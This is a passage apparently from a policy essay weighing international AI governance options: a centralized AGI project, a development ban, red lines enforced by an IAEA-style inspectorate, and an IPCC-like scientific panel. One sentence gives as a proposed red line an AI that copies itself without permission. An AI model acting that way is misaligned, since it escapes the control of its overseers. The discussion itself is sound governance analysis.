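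A joint project could separate the job of estimating risks from the job of managing them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development and is independent of the people managing the risks. The project would also plan what to do if it discovered an unacceptable danger, if someone stole the model's weights, or if insiders tried to seize power. These measures would make it easier to stop development, provided that the team could halt the work itself and not just report its estimate to someone who wanted to continue.

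They don't answer the alchemist argument, which is about knowledge rather than management. The best reply is that experiments eventually turned alchemy into chemistry. An institute that studied existing models and built nothing more capable could look for the missing knowledge at much lower risk. Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly to an institute that would keep building smarter systems, so much of their criticism doesn't apply to a project restricted to safety research. They would still worry that its leaders might relax the restriction later.

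Supporters of joint development can also question how long a ban alone would last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million six years later, and many more people could afford to break the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop both the training runs and the research that makes them cheaper, which would slow the fall in costs but require much more policing. They suggest using the time gained to make adult humans more intelligent, which could itself take decades.

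It is very hard to know in advance whether present methods would control a system smarter than people, because success with weaker systems doesn't prove that a method will work on stronger ones. Whether governments could enforce a ban for decades is a separate, political question. Someone who thinks the methods are hopeless should want the ban even if it is unlikely to succeed.

### Red lines and inspectors

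Some campaigners think that talk of a CERN for AI distracts governments from stopping dangerous development. They argue that politicians are likely to fund a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. In their view, the safest version would require those companies to pause and merge, which they won't do. The campaigners therefore want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, such as releasing an AI that copies itself without permission. An inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would then check that everyone obeyed.

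This position has prominent supporters. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA for AI in 2023. A call for red lines on AI, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* in French), lists more than 300 well-known signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. A year later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

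Research can show developers how to build AI safely, but it can't make them do it, which is the problem an inspection body addresses. Inspectors also need research to learn how to recognise when a model has exceeded a limit and how to check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving a joint project a special team to develop such methods. A small international institute could do the same work without training frontier models.

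Countries also need to let inspectors in. Ho and colleagues expect some to stay out because they fear that others will cheat undetected or that inspections will expose their own secrets. They suggest rewarding countries that join with access to AI or computing resources, and possibly banning AI imports from countries that don't meet the standards, much as countries refuse flights from places without proper aviation safety. Belfield's proposal for the Future of Life Institute pairs an inspection agency with a joint project, and access to the project's models could give countries a reason to accept the red lines.

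The nuclear precedent partly supports Belfield. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one of its main purposes was to help countries use nuclear power. Countries without bombs later promised not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspection alone would have attracted them less. Inspection also had serious gaps, since inspectors failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

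The argument that a joint project would distract from red lines depends mostly on which is more likely to win political support. It is right about a merger of the leading companies, which have strong reasons to refuse. But red lines face some of the same opposition, since Trump rejected global rules for AI as recently as November. The two ideas also don't always compete for the same people or money. The research ministries paying for EFAI couldn't easily spend its supercomputer budget on negotiating a treaty instead. The two are more likely to compete for politicians' attention, if ministers launch a laboratory and then tell voters that they have dealt with safety.

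Forethought's series describes an alternative in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI passed certain thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. This would need neither a laboratory nor a permanent inspectorate at the start. But a month is very short for drafting treaties, since ITER's members took a year and a half to choose a site. The delegates would have to arrive with drafts they had already negotiated.

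### A scientific panel

Frazier wants researchers to identify the risks of AI before governments write rules or set up a laboratory. Governments could then regulate what the evidence shows to be dangerous, and then fund research into whatever remains unclear. He argues that the work should be international because no single government is likely to supply enough money, expertise and independence, and national institutes come under pressure to promote their own countries' industries. He would prefer to give this work to a panel like the IPCC, whose experts would meet at intervals.

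A panel costs little, and its members don't have to share chips or secrets. But his best example, an American institute funded by car insurers, supports a different kind of body. He describes how the institute crashes cars to find their weaknesses, and how regulators use the results to improve safety standards. Unlike the IPCC, the institute runs its own tests, and fewer than ten research engineers and scientists do the core of its work. An AI institute of this kind would have its own testers and computers, which would make it closer to the AI Safety Project.

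Ho and colleagues also doubt that the IPCC's method suits AI. One recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments would nominate some of the experts, and in a young field with few settled findings, political disagreements could easily look like scientific ones. Climate assessments also take years, and if an AI assessment took as long, many of the models under review would be obsolete before it was finished.

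Frazier disagrees with supporters of a central laboratory mainly about what countries will agree to set up, and events have favoured him on that point. About 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025, with advisers from 30 countries, and in August the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Bengio's group soon began issuing shorter updates between its main reports, which makes slowness less of a problem. The group still depends on other people's experiments, and the companies that run many of the most important ones decide how much to publish.
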